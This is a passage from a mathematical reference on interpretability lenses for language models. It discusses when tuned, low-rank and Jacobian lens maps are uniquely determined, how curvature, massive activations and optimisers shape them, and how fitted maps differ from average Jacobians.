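$$\ell(\theta + \theta'/\alpha) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(\theta').$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the left side approaches $\ell(\theta)$, so $\ell(\theta) \le \ell(\theta')$. Swapping the two translators gives the reverse inequality, so the loss could be convex only if it were the same for all translators.

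A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $d = 2$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that normalised vectors have length one, and let the vocabulary be "east", "west", "north" and "south", with token rows $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. At some middle layer, the same hidden state occurs equally often in two kinds of text. Later layers add information from earlier tokens, so the final normalised state is $(0, 1)$ in the first kind and $(0, -1)$ in the second. The model gives "north" a probability of 0.53 and "south" 0.07 in the first kind, and the reverse in the second.

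At this hidden state, a translator has to output a single point on the circle. Its expected KL divergence is smallest at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, where it is 0.46 nats, and rises to 1.09 between these points. Two translators, one favouring "north" and the other "south", are therefore equally good. A direct map would give the average of the two distributions, with probability 0.30 for each of these words, and reach a divergence of 0.20. A translator can't do this because no point on the circle corresponds to the average.

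An exact tie needs this symmetry and would be a coincidence in a trained network, but local minima of unequal depth can occur without such a coincidence. If all the texts in the example were of the first kind, a translator could match the model perfectly at $(0, 1)$. The opposite point $(0, -1)$ would still be a local minimum, with a divergence of 0.92, and gradient descent that started close to it would stay there.

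Results for related problems are mixed. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies a model of the translator's form, with a learned linear map, normalised outputs and a fixed classifier. Its loss is not convex, so the paper proves its theorems only under simplifying conditions. But *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) cites a theorem of Yaras and colleagues that, even with a non-convex loss, every critical point is a global optimum when features and class vectors are both normalised and both free to vary. A translator is more constrained, since $W_U$ stays frozen and one matrix must map all hidden states. Martínez proved in 1994 that a quadratic function on a sphere has at most one local minimum that is not global, as *New results on the local-nonglobal minimizers of the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2024) recounts. A squared-error version of the compass example would therefore have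 at most one such minimum, but the result doesn't extend to a loss summed over many states that share one $L$.

### Factors of a low-rank lens

Low-rank lenses write the translator as $L = I + BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times k$, $A$ has size $k \times d$ and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. (These letters are the custom in the literature, and this $A$ is unrelated to the direct map.) The factors are never identifiable, because for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $G$

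$$BA = (BG^{-1})(GA).$$

*GPart* (2026) derives this equivalence for LoRA, the fine-tuning method that low-rank lenses are modeled on. It warns that any method that measures the columns of $B$ or the rows of $A$ individually will give results that depend on an arbitrary choice. With $k = 64$, the matrix $G$ has 4,096 free entries. Training may return any of the equivalent pairs, so there is no basis for interpreting a single row of $A$ as a direction the lens detects, or a single column of $B$ as a direction it adds to the output.

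The product is better to study. *W2T* (2026) uses its singular value decomposition, which is unique up to signs and up to rotations among directions with equal singular values. Even the product is identifiable only as far as $L$ is. For example, under LayerNorm, adding the same number to all $d$ entries of a column of $B$ does not change the word probabilities.

The low-rank form removes the free scale when $2k < d$. If $I + M_1$ and $\alpha(I + M_1) = I + M_2$ are both admissible, with $M_1$ and $M_2$ of rank at most $k$, then $(\alpha - 1)I = M_2 - \alpha M_1$ has rank at most $2k$, which is less than $d$, so $\alpha = 1$. In a full-rank translator, by contrast, the rank of $L - I$ is not identifiable. If $L = I + BA$, the equivalent translator $1.1\,L$ differs from the identity by $0.1\,I + 1.1\,BA$, which generally has full rank. This affects how to interpret the finding by Pettyjohn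 and colleagues that the numerical rank of $L - I$ in full-rank lenses for GPT-2 Small stayed close to $d$ throughout training. To account for the free scale, one would first find the multiple of $L$ closest to a low-rank change of the identity.

When $k = 1$, the matrix $G$ is a single number, so the product determines the two factors up to scale and sign. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains that researchers have adopted rank-one fine-tuning as an interpretability tool for this reason, but objects that a single direction must then represent everything the fine-tuning changed. Ward and colleagues (2025), whom it cites, found that such directions respond to a single recognisable concept about as often as ordinary neurons do.

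## Maps that are unique on paper but not in practice

The direct map is unique, apart from the softmax constant, even when the hidden states vary very little in some directions and some tokens are very improbable. In real models, some of these variances and probabilities are tiny, so the loss is almost flat around its minimum and two training runs can end with very different matrices.

### The curvature of the direct map's loss

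The second derivatives of the loss determine how fast it rises as a weight moves away from the minimum. In the uniqueness proof, the second derivative in a direction $D$ was the average variance of the logit changes $Dh$ over tokens drawn from the lens distribution $q$. Stacking the rows of $A$ into one long vector gives the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{diag}(q) - qq^\top) \otimes hh^\top\big].$$

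The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the $V \times V$ matrix on its left multiplies a full copy of the $d \times d$ matrix on its right. For LLaMA-3-8B, $H$ would have 525 million rows, so nobody computes it in full, but the formula for a single token is simple. Add $tn$ to the row for token $v$, where $n$ has length one, and let $b_v$ adjust. Near the minimum the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2$, with

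$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[q_v(1 - q_v)] \cdot \text{Var}_v(n \cdot h).$$

Here $\text{Var}_v$ is the variance over hidden states, with each state weighted by $q_v(1 - q_v)$. The curvature is small if the states hardly vary along $n$. It is also small if the token is almost never probable, because the first factor cannot exceed the token's average probability. For a token with an average probability of $10^{-6}$, the curvature is at most a millionth of the variance along $n$.

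Such tokens are common. Average probabilities sum to one, so their mean over the 128,256 tokens of LLaMA-3-8B is $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and most tokens fall below it because a few have most of the probability. Suppose a token has a probability of $10^{-6}$ at every state, and an error in its row causes normally distributed shifts in its logit with a standard deviation of 2. The lens then gets this token's probability wrong by a factor of more than seven at about a third of the states, but the expected KL divergence rises by only $6 \times 10^{-6}$ nats.

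Flat directions also take longer to train. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $H$ by $1 - \eta\kappa$ at each step, where $\kappa$ is now the eigenvalue. It diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\kappa_{\max}$. With $\eta = 1/\kappa_{\max}$, a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature keeps 78 per cent of its initial error after 250 steps, and one with a millionth keeps 99.98 per cent.

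More training data helps only slowly. The tuned lens was trained on about 65 million tokens per layer. Over that many positions, a token with average probability $10^{-6}$ has a total probability of 65. If this total comes from contexts where the token's probability is near one half, there are about 130 such contexts, and their hidden states span at most 130 of the 4,096 dimensions. The many other positions, where the token is very improbable, barely constrain its row in the remaining dimensions. This may be why Belrose and colleagues found new unembeddings harder to train than translators.

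### How a translator pools information across tokens

A translator has no separate row for each token. Write $W = W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ for the frozen unembedding with the normalisation's weights folded in, $y = Lh + b$ for the translator's output, and $J$ for the derivative of the remaining part of the normalisation at $y$. If $L$ moves in the direction $D$, the second derivative of the loss is approximately

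$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Dh)^\top M\,(Dh)\big], \qquad M = J^\top W^\top(\text{diag}(q) - qq^\top)\,W J.$$

For an output direction $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the variance of the logit changes across tokens when $y$ moves along $u$. Every plausible token contributes to this variance, so common words can determine how $L$ maps a hidden state. The frozen unembedding row of a rare token then converts the result into that token's score. This greatly improves precision, but it assumes that the rare token's row is right for the translated state. The few contexts in which the token is probable are hardly enough to check that assumption.

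The formula is approximate because the normalisation is not linear, which adds a term that vanishes when $q$ equals the model's distribution $p$. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, derive the same decomposition for the model's own later layers and bound the extra term by a multiple of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence at the given state. For a lens, $\varepsilon$ is small on the last layers but can be a nat or more on early layers, where the extra term may be as large as the main one.

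A translator can still be poorly determined if the hidden states barely vary along some input direction or if plausible tokens barely differ along some output direction. The singular values of the unembedding seem to measure how much plausible tokens differ along each output direction.

### The singular values of the unembedding

These values are very uneven. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, gives the first two as 409.66 and 107.16 for Gemma-2-2B, 135.43 and 22.88 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 21.76 and 11.44 for GPT-OSS-120B. He decomposed the raw matrices without subtracting the average token row, so part of each leading value may come from the component shared by all tokens, which has no effect on the softmax output. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports that even after centring, GPT-2's token embeddings, which also serve as its unembedding, have roughly 10 to 30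 singular values that are clearly larger than the rest, which are roughly equal.

Changing a hidden state along the unembedding's smallest singular directions can alter the prediction more than an equally long change in random directions, so the loss is not necessarily flattest there. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this on ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu took the final hidden state, replaced its component in the bottom 5 per cent of singular directions with an average value, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes in random subspaces. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but in every model it produced an average KL divergence from the original prediction that was several times larger.

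The reason is in the matrix $M$. Leaving out $J$, the curvature along $u$ is

$$u^\top W^\top(\text{diag}(q) - qq^\top)\,W u = \sum_{v<w} q_v q_w\,\big((W_v - W_w)\cdot u\big)^2,$$

with $W_v$ the row of token $v$. A singular value counts all pairs of tokens equally, and nearly all of them are pairs of implausible tokens. The curvature counts a pair in proportion to the product of its probabilities. After "She poured the milk into the", what matters is whether "cup" and "glass" differ along $u$, and Xu found that the two leading candidates often differ most along the directions to which the vocabulary as a whole responds least.

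The replacement changed the prediction more than a random change did in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect disappeared when Xu raised the softmax temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens. A lens also tends to spread its probability over many tokens at early layers, so the small singular directions might be flat there, but Xu tested only the final hidden state.

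### How unevenly hidden states vary

The most extreme feature on the input side is a handful of entries with enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common threshold of a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations stay in the same entries of the vector whatever the text in the LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models it examines. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports magnitudes of about 6,000 in a GPT model and finds that they grow with model size in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

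Models differ in which tokens have these large values. In those three families, every token's hidden state contains them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces those in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the first token's hidden state suddenly grows, and the residual stream then carries the large values to later layers. They are hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for the answer, but training rebuilt the outlier inside that channel.

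Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 6,000 at the first of every 1,024 positions and near zero elsewhere, while the other entries have a variance of 1. The outlier's variance is about 35,000. A step size small enough for this entry would move a direct map less than 1 per cent of the way along the other entries in 250 steps. This problem is much smaller for a translator, because the normalisation divides the large state by its own size. If $L$ is close to the identity and $d$ is 4,096, the outlier's contribution to the curvature falls from about 35,000 to about 4.

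*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) finds that massive activations, which are very large entries of the hidden state, vary little across inputs. An entry that is close to 6,000 at every position is practically a second bias. Training can put the same offset in $b$ or in the matrix column that multiplies this entry, so someone who inspects the column can't tell whether it describes a response to the hidden state or a constant.

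Outliers also distort the figures researchers use to summarise a spectrum. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) defines two such figures from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance $\Sigma$. The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the share of $\lambda_i$ in the total, and the 95 per cent rank is the number of leading eigenvalues that make up 95 per cent of the total. With one eigenvalue of 35,000 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 1, the effective rank is 3.3 and the 95 per cent rank is 2,142, even though all 4,096 directions vary and all but one vary equally. Neither figure measures how small the smallest eigenvalues are, which is what matters for the uniqueness of a lens.

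Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier entries dominate the covariance in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onwards. Theory suggests that the spectrum would be uneven even without such outliers, at least at the input. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under its assumptions about word frequencies, that the $k$-th eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance falls off as $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. The first eigenvalue would then be more than 4,096 times the 4,096th.

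Several recent papers report that language models use very few directions, but they mostly measure how the model responds to a hidden state, whereas a lens's curvature on the input side depends on how the states vary. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, at almost every layer, small changes within the directions to which a model's prediction is most sensitive produced KL divergences orders of magnitude larger than changes of equal length outside them. The effective number of sensitive directions was far below the width of the hidden state. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, finds that for any one input a linear map of very low rank reproduces the computation of Llama 3, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3. Both results hold for one input at a time, but a lens is fitted to an average over inputs. If each text has its own few sensitive directions, that average can cover the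 whole space.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) averages over texts and finds 95 per cent of the energy of a gradient covariance in about 96 directions for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen3-14B and 107 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. But each figure comes from 200 text prefixes, so none could have exceeded 200, and the paper reports that the leading directions changed between halves of the sample.

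### What fills the undetermined directions

Every entry of a fitted matrix has some value, including the entries that the data leave open. Where that value comes from depends on the optimiser. For a translator, the gradient of the loss at one position is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial L} = g\,h^\top, \qquad g = J^\top W^\top(q - p).$$

Plain gradient descent changes each row of the translator $L$ only by a linear combination of the hidden states in the training data. If a direction $n$ is orthogonal to all of those hidden states, $Ln$ never changes. A translator initialized as the identity therefore still has $Ln = n$ after training, as in the logit lens. Momentum and gradient-norm clipping don't alter this, because they only rescale and combine the same gradients.

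If $n \cdot h$ is a nonzero constant $c$, $Ln$ changes by $c$ times the change in the bias. The matrix then contributes a fraction $c^2/(c^2 + 1)$ of the learned offset. For $c = 6{,}000$, the bias contributes only about one part in 36 million.

Weight decay shrinks the stored parameters at every step, so undetermined directions drift towards zero if the code stores $L$ and towards the identity if it stores $L - I$. Belrose and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a weight decay of $10^{-3}$ and a learning rate that fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 250 steps. Applied to $L$ itself, that schedule would multiply a direction without data by about 0.88 without momentum, or by about 0.3 with the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, leaving a scaled-down logit lens in those directions.

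The argument about spans fails for Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks. Adam divides the running average of each entry's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, and the rescaled rows are no longer combinations of hidden states. On the corpus where every hidden state had the form $(s, 2s)$, plain gradient descent starting from zero keeps each row a multiple of $(1, 2)$, and at the minimum the row for "cat" minus the row for "fish" is $(0.6, 1.2)$. Under Adam, the second entry of a row still has twice the gradient of the first, but the division removes the factor of two, so both entries take the same steps and the difference between the rows ends up as $(1, 1)$. The two maps agree on every state in the corpus, but at the state $(1, 0)$ they give log-odds of 0.6 and 1 for "cat" against "fish".

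The solution Adam reaches would also change if the hidden state's axes were rotated. But Adam has a practical advantage here, because massive activations occur in fixed entries of the hidden state, and a separate scale for each entry prevents them from slowing down learning for the other entries.

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained their lenses with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and set the decay to zero. Their low-rank lenses start with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. This has an odd consequence that holds even for plain gradient descent. Updates to $A$ are again combinations of hidden states, so $An$ keeps its random initial value $A_0 n$ for any $n$ orthogonal to them, while $B$ grows as training proceeds. The result is

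$$Ln = n + BA_0 n.$$

A full-rank translator trained by plain gradient descent leaves such a direction unchanged, while the low-rank translator maps it to an output that depends on the random seed.

### Rank and seeds on GPT-2 Small

The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from experiments by Pettyjohn and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. They trained translators of nine ranks and a full-rank one, each for 1,000 steps of 262,144 tokens, and evaluated them on 131,072 tokens of held-out text. The KL divergences below are measured against the model's final distribution. Agreement is the share of positions where a lens has the same top token as the full-rank lens.

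| Lens | KL, final layer | KL, mean of 12 layers | Agreement, final layer | Agreement, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.0411 | 0.543 | 100% | 100% |
| Rank 4 | 0.0574 | 0.878 | 85.3% | 53.5% |
| Rank 64 | 0.0431 | 0.600 | 88.8% | 70.3% |
| Rank 128 | 0.0402 | 0.574 | 90.0% | 74.6% |
| Rank 384 | 0.0362 | 0.539 | 91.5% | 79.3% |

They then tested whether the rank-64 lens was simply a compressed copy of the full-rank one. The best rank-64 approximation of the full-rank deviation $L - I$ keeps 59 per cent of its Frobenius energy, the sum of its squared entries. Replacing the deviation with this approximation raised the final-layer KL divergence by 54 per cent, to about 0.063, which is worse than a lens trained directly at rank 4. The lens trained at rank 64 came within 7 per cent of the full-rank lens. Projecting the deviation onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the divergence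 more than tenfold.

The rank-64 deviation can be no closer to the full-rank deviation than the best rank-64 approximation is, so the two must differ by at least $\sqrt{0.41}$, or 64 per cent, of the size of the full-rank one. Retraining the full-rank lens with other seeds gave final-layer divergences from 0.039 to 0.049, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the full-rank and rank-64 lenses. The two matrices therefore predict the model's output about equally well at the last layer, even though they differ by more than half the size of the full-rank matrix's deviation from the identity.

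Some of the distance between them may be harmless. Because a translator's scale is free, the full-rank deviation may contain a multiple of the identity, which would add energy that no rank-64 matrix can capture. The approximation is also optimal only if all input directions count equally, and hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Xu's work on the unembedding suggests that this matters. Removing directions by singular value alone raised the loss more than removing random ones, while a method that accounted for the states' variance did better than random in most models. A truncation of the translator weighted in the same way might lose much less than 54 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that the full-rank lens is hard to compress in general.

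Every rank-384 translator is also an admissible full-rank translator, so the lowest divergence attainable at full rank can't be higher than at rank 384. Yet the full-rank run ended at 0.0411 and the rank-384 run at 0.0362, which is lower than any of the three full-rank seeds. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with 262 million training tokens and about 590,000 parameters. More probably, the full-rank training had not reached its minimum. Pettyjohn and colleagues consider 1,000 steps past convergence because the divergence had levelled off, but their learning rate also fell to zero at that point, which would level off the divergence even if training had not reached the minimum. The 59 per cent was therefore probably measured on a matrix that had not yet converged to the estimand.

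At earlier layers, the lenses often predict different top tokens. The rank-64 and full-rank lenses disagree at 43 per cent of positions at the first layer and at 30 per cent averaged over all layers. Even the rank-384 lens disagrees with the full-rank lens at 21 per cent, although its mean divergence from the model's final prediction is only slightly lower, so lenses with similar divergence can still make different errors. Most people use a lens to look at the top word in the early and middle layers, and the word they see would often depend on the parameterisation.

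All of this comes from one small model. For LLaMA-3-8B, the rank-64 lens detected prompt injections as well as the full-rank one, within statistical uncertainty, but this comparison tested usefulness in applications, where two quite different matrices can both succeed. Belrose and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a larger model. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which was smaller when the two layers' hidden states had similar covariances (rank correlation $-0.78$). Many different matrices therefore work passably at any one layer.

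### Penalties and rank limits as remedies

Adding a penalty on the size of the weights is the standard response to a flat loss. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance from some default matrix, the direct map's objective has exactly one minimum for any positive $\lambda$. Along an eigenvector with curvature $\kappa$, and in the quadratic approximation, the minimiser travels the fraction

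$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \lambda}$$

of the way from the default to the value that the data favour. With $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ and $\kappa = 10^{-6}$ this is a tenth of a per cent. The entry is now unique, and it is almost entirely the default.

For a translator, the choice of default determines whether the loss has a minimum. If the penalty pulls $L$ and $b$ towards zero, halving both cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves the word probabilities unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant $\varepsilon$ in the normalisation. Repeated halving keeps lowering the loss until $\varepsilon$ starts to matter, so without $\varepsilon$ there would be no best translator. A penalty on the distance from the identity avoids this by fixing the scale, although the loss remains non-convex and may still have several minima.

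The two usual defaults make different claims about the model. A translator that returns $n$ unchanged implies that the later layers pass this direction to the output unaltered, which is somewhat plausible in a residual stream. If the translator maps $n$ to zero instead, that implies the direction doesn't affect the next word. We can't tell from the corpus which claim is right if the hidden states never vary along $n$.

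Limiting the rank also means assuming that the coordinates of an intermediate layer differ from those of the last layer in only a few directions. The good fit at rank 64 shows that a map of this kind can predict the final distribution of GPT-2 Small. It is weak evidence that the later layers transform the hidden state in this way, because a full-rank map with a very different matrix fits about as well. The limit also does not remove the dependence on the seed, since $A$ keeps its random starting values in directions that the data do not constrain.

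Penalties and rank limits still save memory, reduce noise and make it easier for others to reproduce a lens. But when they are used, reproducibility is poor evidence that the map is right. Even plain gradient descent from the identity produces exactly the same map in every run along directions with no data.

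## Different fitting objectives define different maps

Even if hidden states vary in every direction, the corpus is unlimited and training reaches the minimum, two researchers could get different matrices for the same layer of the same model because they defined the matrix differently. One might want the matrix that best predicts the final hidden state from the intermediate one, while the other might want the average effect of small changes in the intermediate state on the final one. These definitions have different estimands, and proving that one is unique doesn't show that it equals the other.

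### Three estimands

Write $h$ for the hidden state at one layer and position, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $y$ for the final-layer state that we want to reach from it. The least-squares slope minimises the expected squared error:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|y - (Wh + b)\|^2, \qquad W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad b^* = \mathbb{E}[y] - W^*m.$$

The minimising matrix is unique if $\Sigma$ has full rank. Otherwise, adding any nonzero $N$ with $N\Sigma = 0$ to one minimising matrix gives another, as with the direct map.

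The KL-optimal translator, which the tuned lens approximates, minimises the divergence between word probabilities instead. Least squares weights errors in every entry of $y$ equally, so an entry with a massive activation can dominate the fit even if it hardly affects the next word. The KL divergence weights an error only to the extent that it changes the probabilities of plausible words. The objectives also give different results when the hidden state does not determine $y$. Suppose that, ignoring normalisation, $y$ is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and one hidden state leads to $y = 0$ in half of the texts and $y = 4$ in the other half. Least squares returns the average log-odds, 2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. Minimising the expected KL divergence returns the average probability, 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

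The average Jacobian involves no loss function. The rest of the network computes $y = F(h, c)$, where $c$ stands for the hidden states at the other positions of the same layer. The Jacobian $\partial F/\partial h$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of derivatives of the entries of $y$ with respect to those of $h$ while $c$ stays fixed, and the estimand is its average over the corpus:

$$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right].$$

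If $F$ had the form $Bh + e$ with a constant $e$, then $W^*$ and $\bar{J}$ would both equal $B$, and $B$ with bias $e$ would also be a KL-optimal translator. Real networks are nonlinear and use information from other positions, and either fact is enough to make these maps differ.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens on the average Jacobian. Working at Anthropic, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, they wanted to find the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

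$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;x}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average runs over source positions $t$, all positions $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 prompts $x$ of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with the way the concept is used in that prompt, and averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. For Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobians stop at the penultimate layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

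Their pseudocode sums the derivatives over target positions and averages over source positions, as does *REVEAL* (2026), a study of the internal states of AI agents. For prompts of equal length, this equals a plain average over all pairs of positions multiplied by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the final normalisation removes. But one could also read the formula as averaging over later positions for each source, then over sources. This would raise the share of the total weight on pairs with $t' = t$ from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent and generally produce a different matrix.

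A token's lens vector also depends on whether its definition includes the learned gain $\gamma$ of the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues define the vector as the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$, without the gain. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use the rows of $W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,J_\ell$ because the scores in the readout also depend on $\gamma$. The two vectors for the same token point in different directions unless all entries of $\gamma$ are equal.

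The readout has the form of a translator with $L = J_\ell$ and no bias. The missing bias matters because a derivative describes changes. Near a reference state $h_0$, the final state is approximately $F(h_0, c) + J(h - h_0)$, but the lens multiplies the whole state by $J_\ell$ and drops the constant. It therefore doesn't approximate the final state, and there is little reason to expect it to predict the next word well. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicted the next word worse than even the logit lens through most of the network, while the tuned lens was best at every depth.

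The Jacobian lens avoids the null-space ambiguity of a fitted map. The network defines $F$ for every $h$, including states that no text produces, so backpropagation gives a derivative in all $d$ directions at every state in the corpus. The product $J_\ell n$ is therefore uniquely determined even if the hidden states never vary along $n$. The matrix $2J_\ell$ would give the same word probabilities, but only $J_\ell$ satisfies the definition.

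The drawback is that $J_\ell n$ then depends entirely on how the network would respond to states that it never produces. Suppose the final state has the single entry $y = h_1 + \sin(100\,h_2)$, and $h_2$ is always zero on the corpus. The derivative with respect to $h_2$ is 100 and the derivative with respect to $h_1$ is 1, so the average Jacobian makes $h_2$ look far more important. But $h_2$ contributes nothing on the corpus, and no change to it can move $y$ by more than 1. Least squares does not determine the coefficient of $h_2$, while the average Jacobian sets it to 100, which is the correct derivative but is of little use for understanding how the model processes ordinary text.

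Sampling error is less of a concern. With only ten prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. These comparisons measure how useful the readouts are, not whether the matrix has converged. Gurnee and colleagues note that individual Jacobians sometimes have such heavy tails that the choice between their mean and median matters.

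### When average derivatives equal regression slopes

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average Jacobian is approximately a regression slope, which would make it easier to interpret. They treat the average of the present and later final states as a function $f$ of $h$ alone, then apply Stein's identity (1981).

Suppose that $h$ has a smooth positive density $p$ and that $f(h)\,p(h)$ goes to zero as $h$ grows. For entry $i$ of $f$ and entry $j$ of $h$, integration by parts gives

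$$\mathbb{E}[\partial_j f_i] = \int \partial_j f_i\; p\; dh = -\int f_i\; \partial_j p\; dh = -\mathbb{E}[f_i\, s_j], \qquad s = \nabla \log p.$$

Statisticians call $s$ the score. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a Gaussian the score is $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - m)$, and substituting this yields

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h - m)^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1} = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^*.$$

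For any other density, let $r(h) = s(h) + \Sigma^{-1}(h - m)$ be the part of the score that departs from the Gaussian form. The same substitution gives Yan and colleagues' bias formula:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f)\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the Frobenius norm of this difference by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|r\|^2}$. The difference is zero if $f$ is affine, whatever the distribution of $h$, so in this setting the slopes can differ only if $f is not affine and $h$ is not Gaussian.

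For $f(h) = h^3$, the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ by a factor of 3. The average derivative is $3\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, and the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ when the distribution of $h$ is symmetric about zero. If $h$ is standard normal, then $\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3$, so both slopes equal 3. If $h$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, then $\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 1/3$ and $\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 1/5$, so the average derivative is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. If $h$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, both moments equal 1, so the average derivative is 3 and the least-squares slope is 1.

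The uniform case also violates a condition of the bias formula, because the density doesn't fall to zero at the ends of the interval. Inside the interval the score is zero, so $r = 3h$ and the formula gives a difference of $+0.6$, but the true difference is $-0.4$. The error of 1 is the end-point term from integration by parts. A corpus is even further from meeting the condition, since a finite set of hidden states has no density. We can apply the formula only to a smooth approximation of the states, and the result will be misleading if the network's derivatives at those states don't represent its behaviour between them.

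Yan and colleagues tested their account on the open model Qwen3-8B. For each source layer, they estimated the error that no linear map can avoid and the difference between $W^*$ and the average Jacobian. Both fell as the source layer approached the target layer, and they report that the measured overall error agreed with the theory. They offer these results as an explanation for the Jacobian lens's noisy readouts in early layers.

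The total error in their theory needs a correction, however. They add the squared prediction error of the best linear map to the squared Frobenius norm of $W^* - \bar{J}$, which has different units. The residual of the least-squares fit is uncorrelated with $h$, so the expected squared error of a map with slope $\bar{J}$ and the best possible bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - (W^*h + b^*)\|^2 + \text{tr}\big((W^* - \bar{J})\,\Sigma\,(W^* - \bar{J})^\top\big).$$

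This agrees with their sum only if $\Sigma$ is the identity. If one entry of the hidden state has a variance tens of thousands of times larger than the others, as in the earlier example of a massive activation, an error in the matching column counts for far more than in their formula.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the use of the Gaussian identity because massive activations and other heavy-tailed entries make hidden states far from Gaussian. They are right that the identity is not guaranteed to hold for such states. It can still hold approximately where the remaining layers are nearly linear in $h$, since an affine function has the same slope under any distribution. This fits the trend that Yan and colleagues found, because fewer nonlinear layers remain near the output.

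### Hidden states at other positions

Even perfectly Gaussian hidden states would not make the Jacobian lens a regression on $h$. Yan and colleagues write the final state as a function of one hidden state, but attention also brings in the states at other positions. Suppose that

$$y = Bh + Cc.$$

Then $\text{Cov}(y, h) = B\Sigma + C\,\text{Cov}(c, h)$, and a regression on $h$ alone returns

$$W^* = B + C\,\text{Cov}(c, h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

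The Jacobian with $c$ fixed is $B$. If all quantities are single numbers with $B = 1$, $C = 2$, unit variances and a correlation of 0.5 between $h$ and $c$, the regression returns 2 and the average derivative is 1. Statisticians call the difference omitted-variable bias because the regression misestimates $B$, but 2 is the right coefficient for predicting $y$ from $h$.

In the "yes" and "no" model at the start of this reference, the omitted variable is the copy of $h_1$ at an earlier position. Omitting it gives the fitted map the coefficients $(1, 1)$, while the Jacobian of the log-odds with respect to the current position's hidden state is $(0, 1)$.

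Stein's argument must therefore include $c$. If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian, applying the identity to both at once gives

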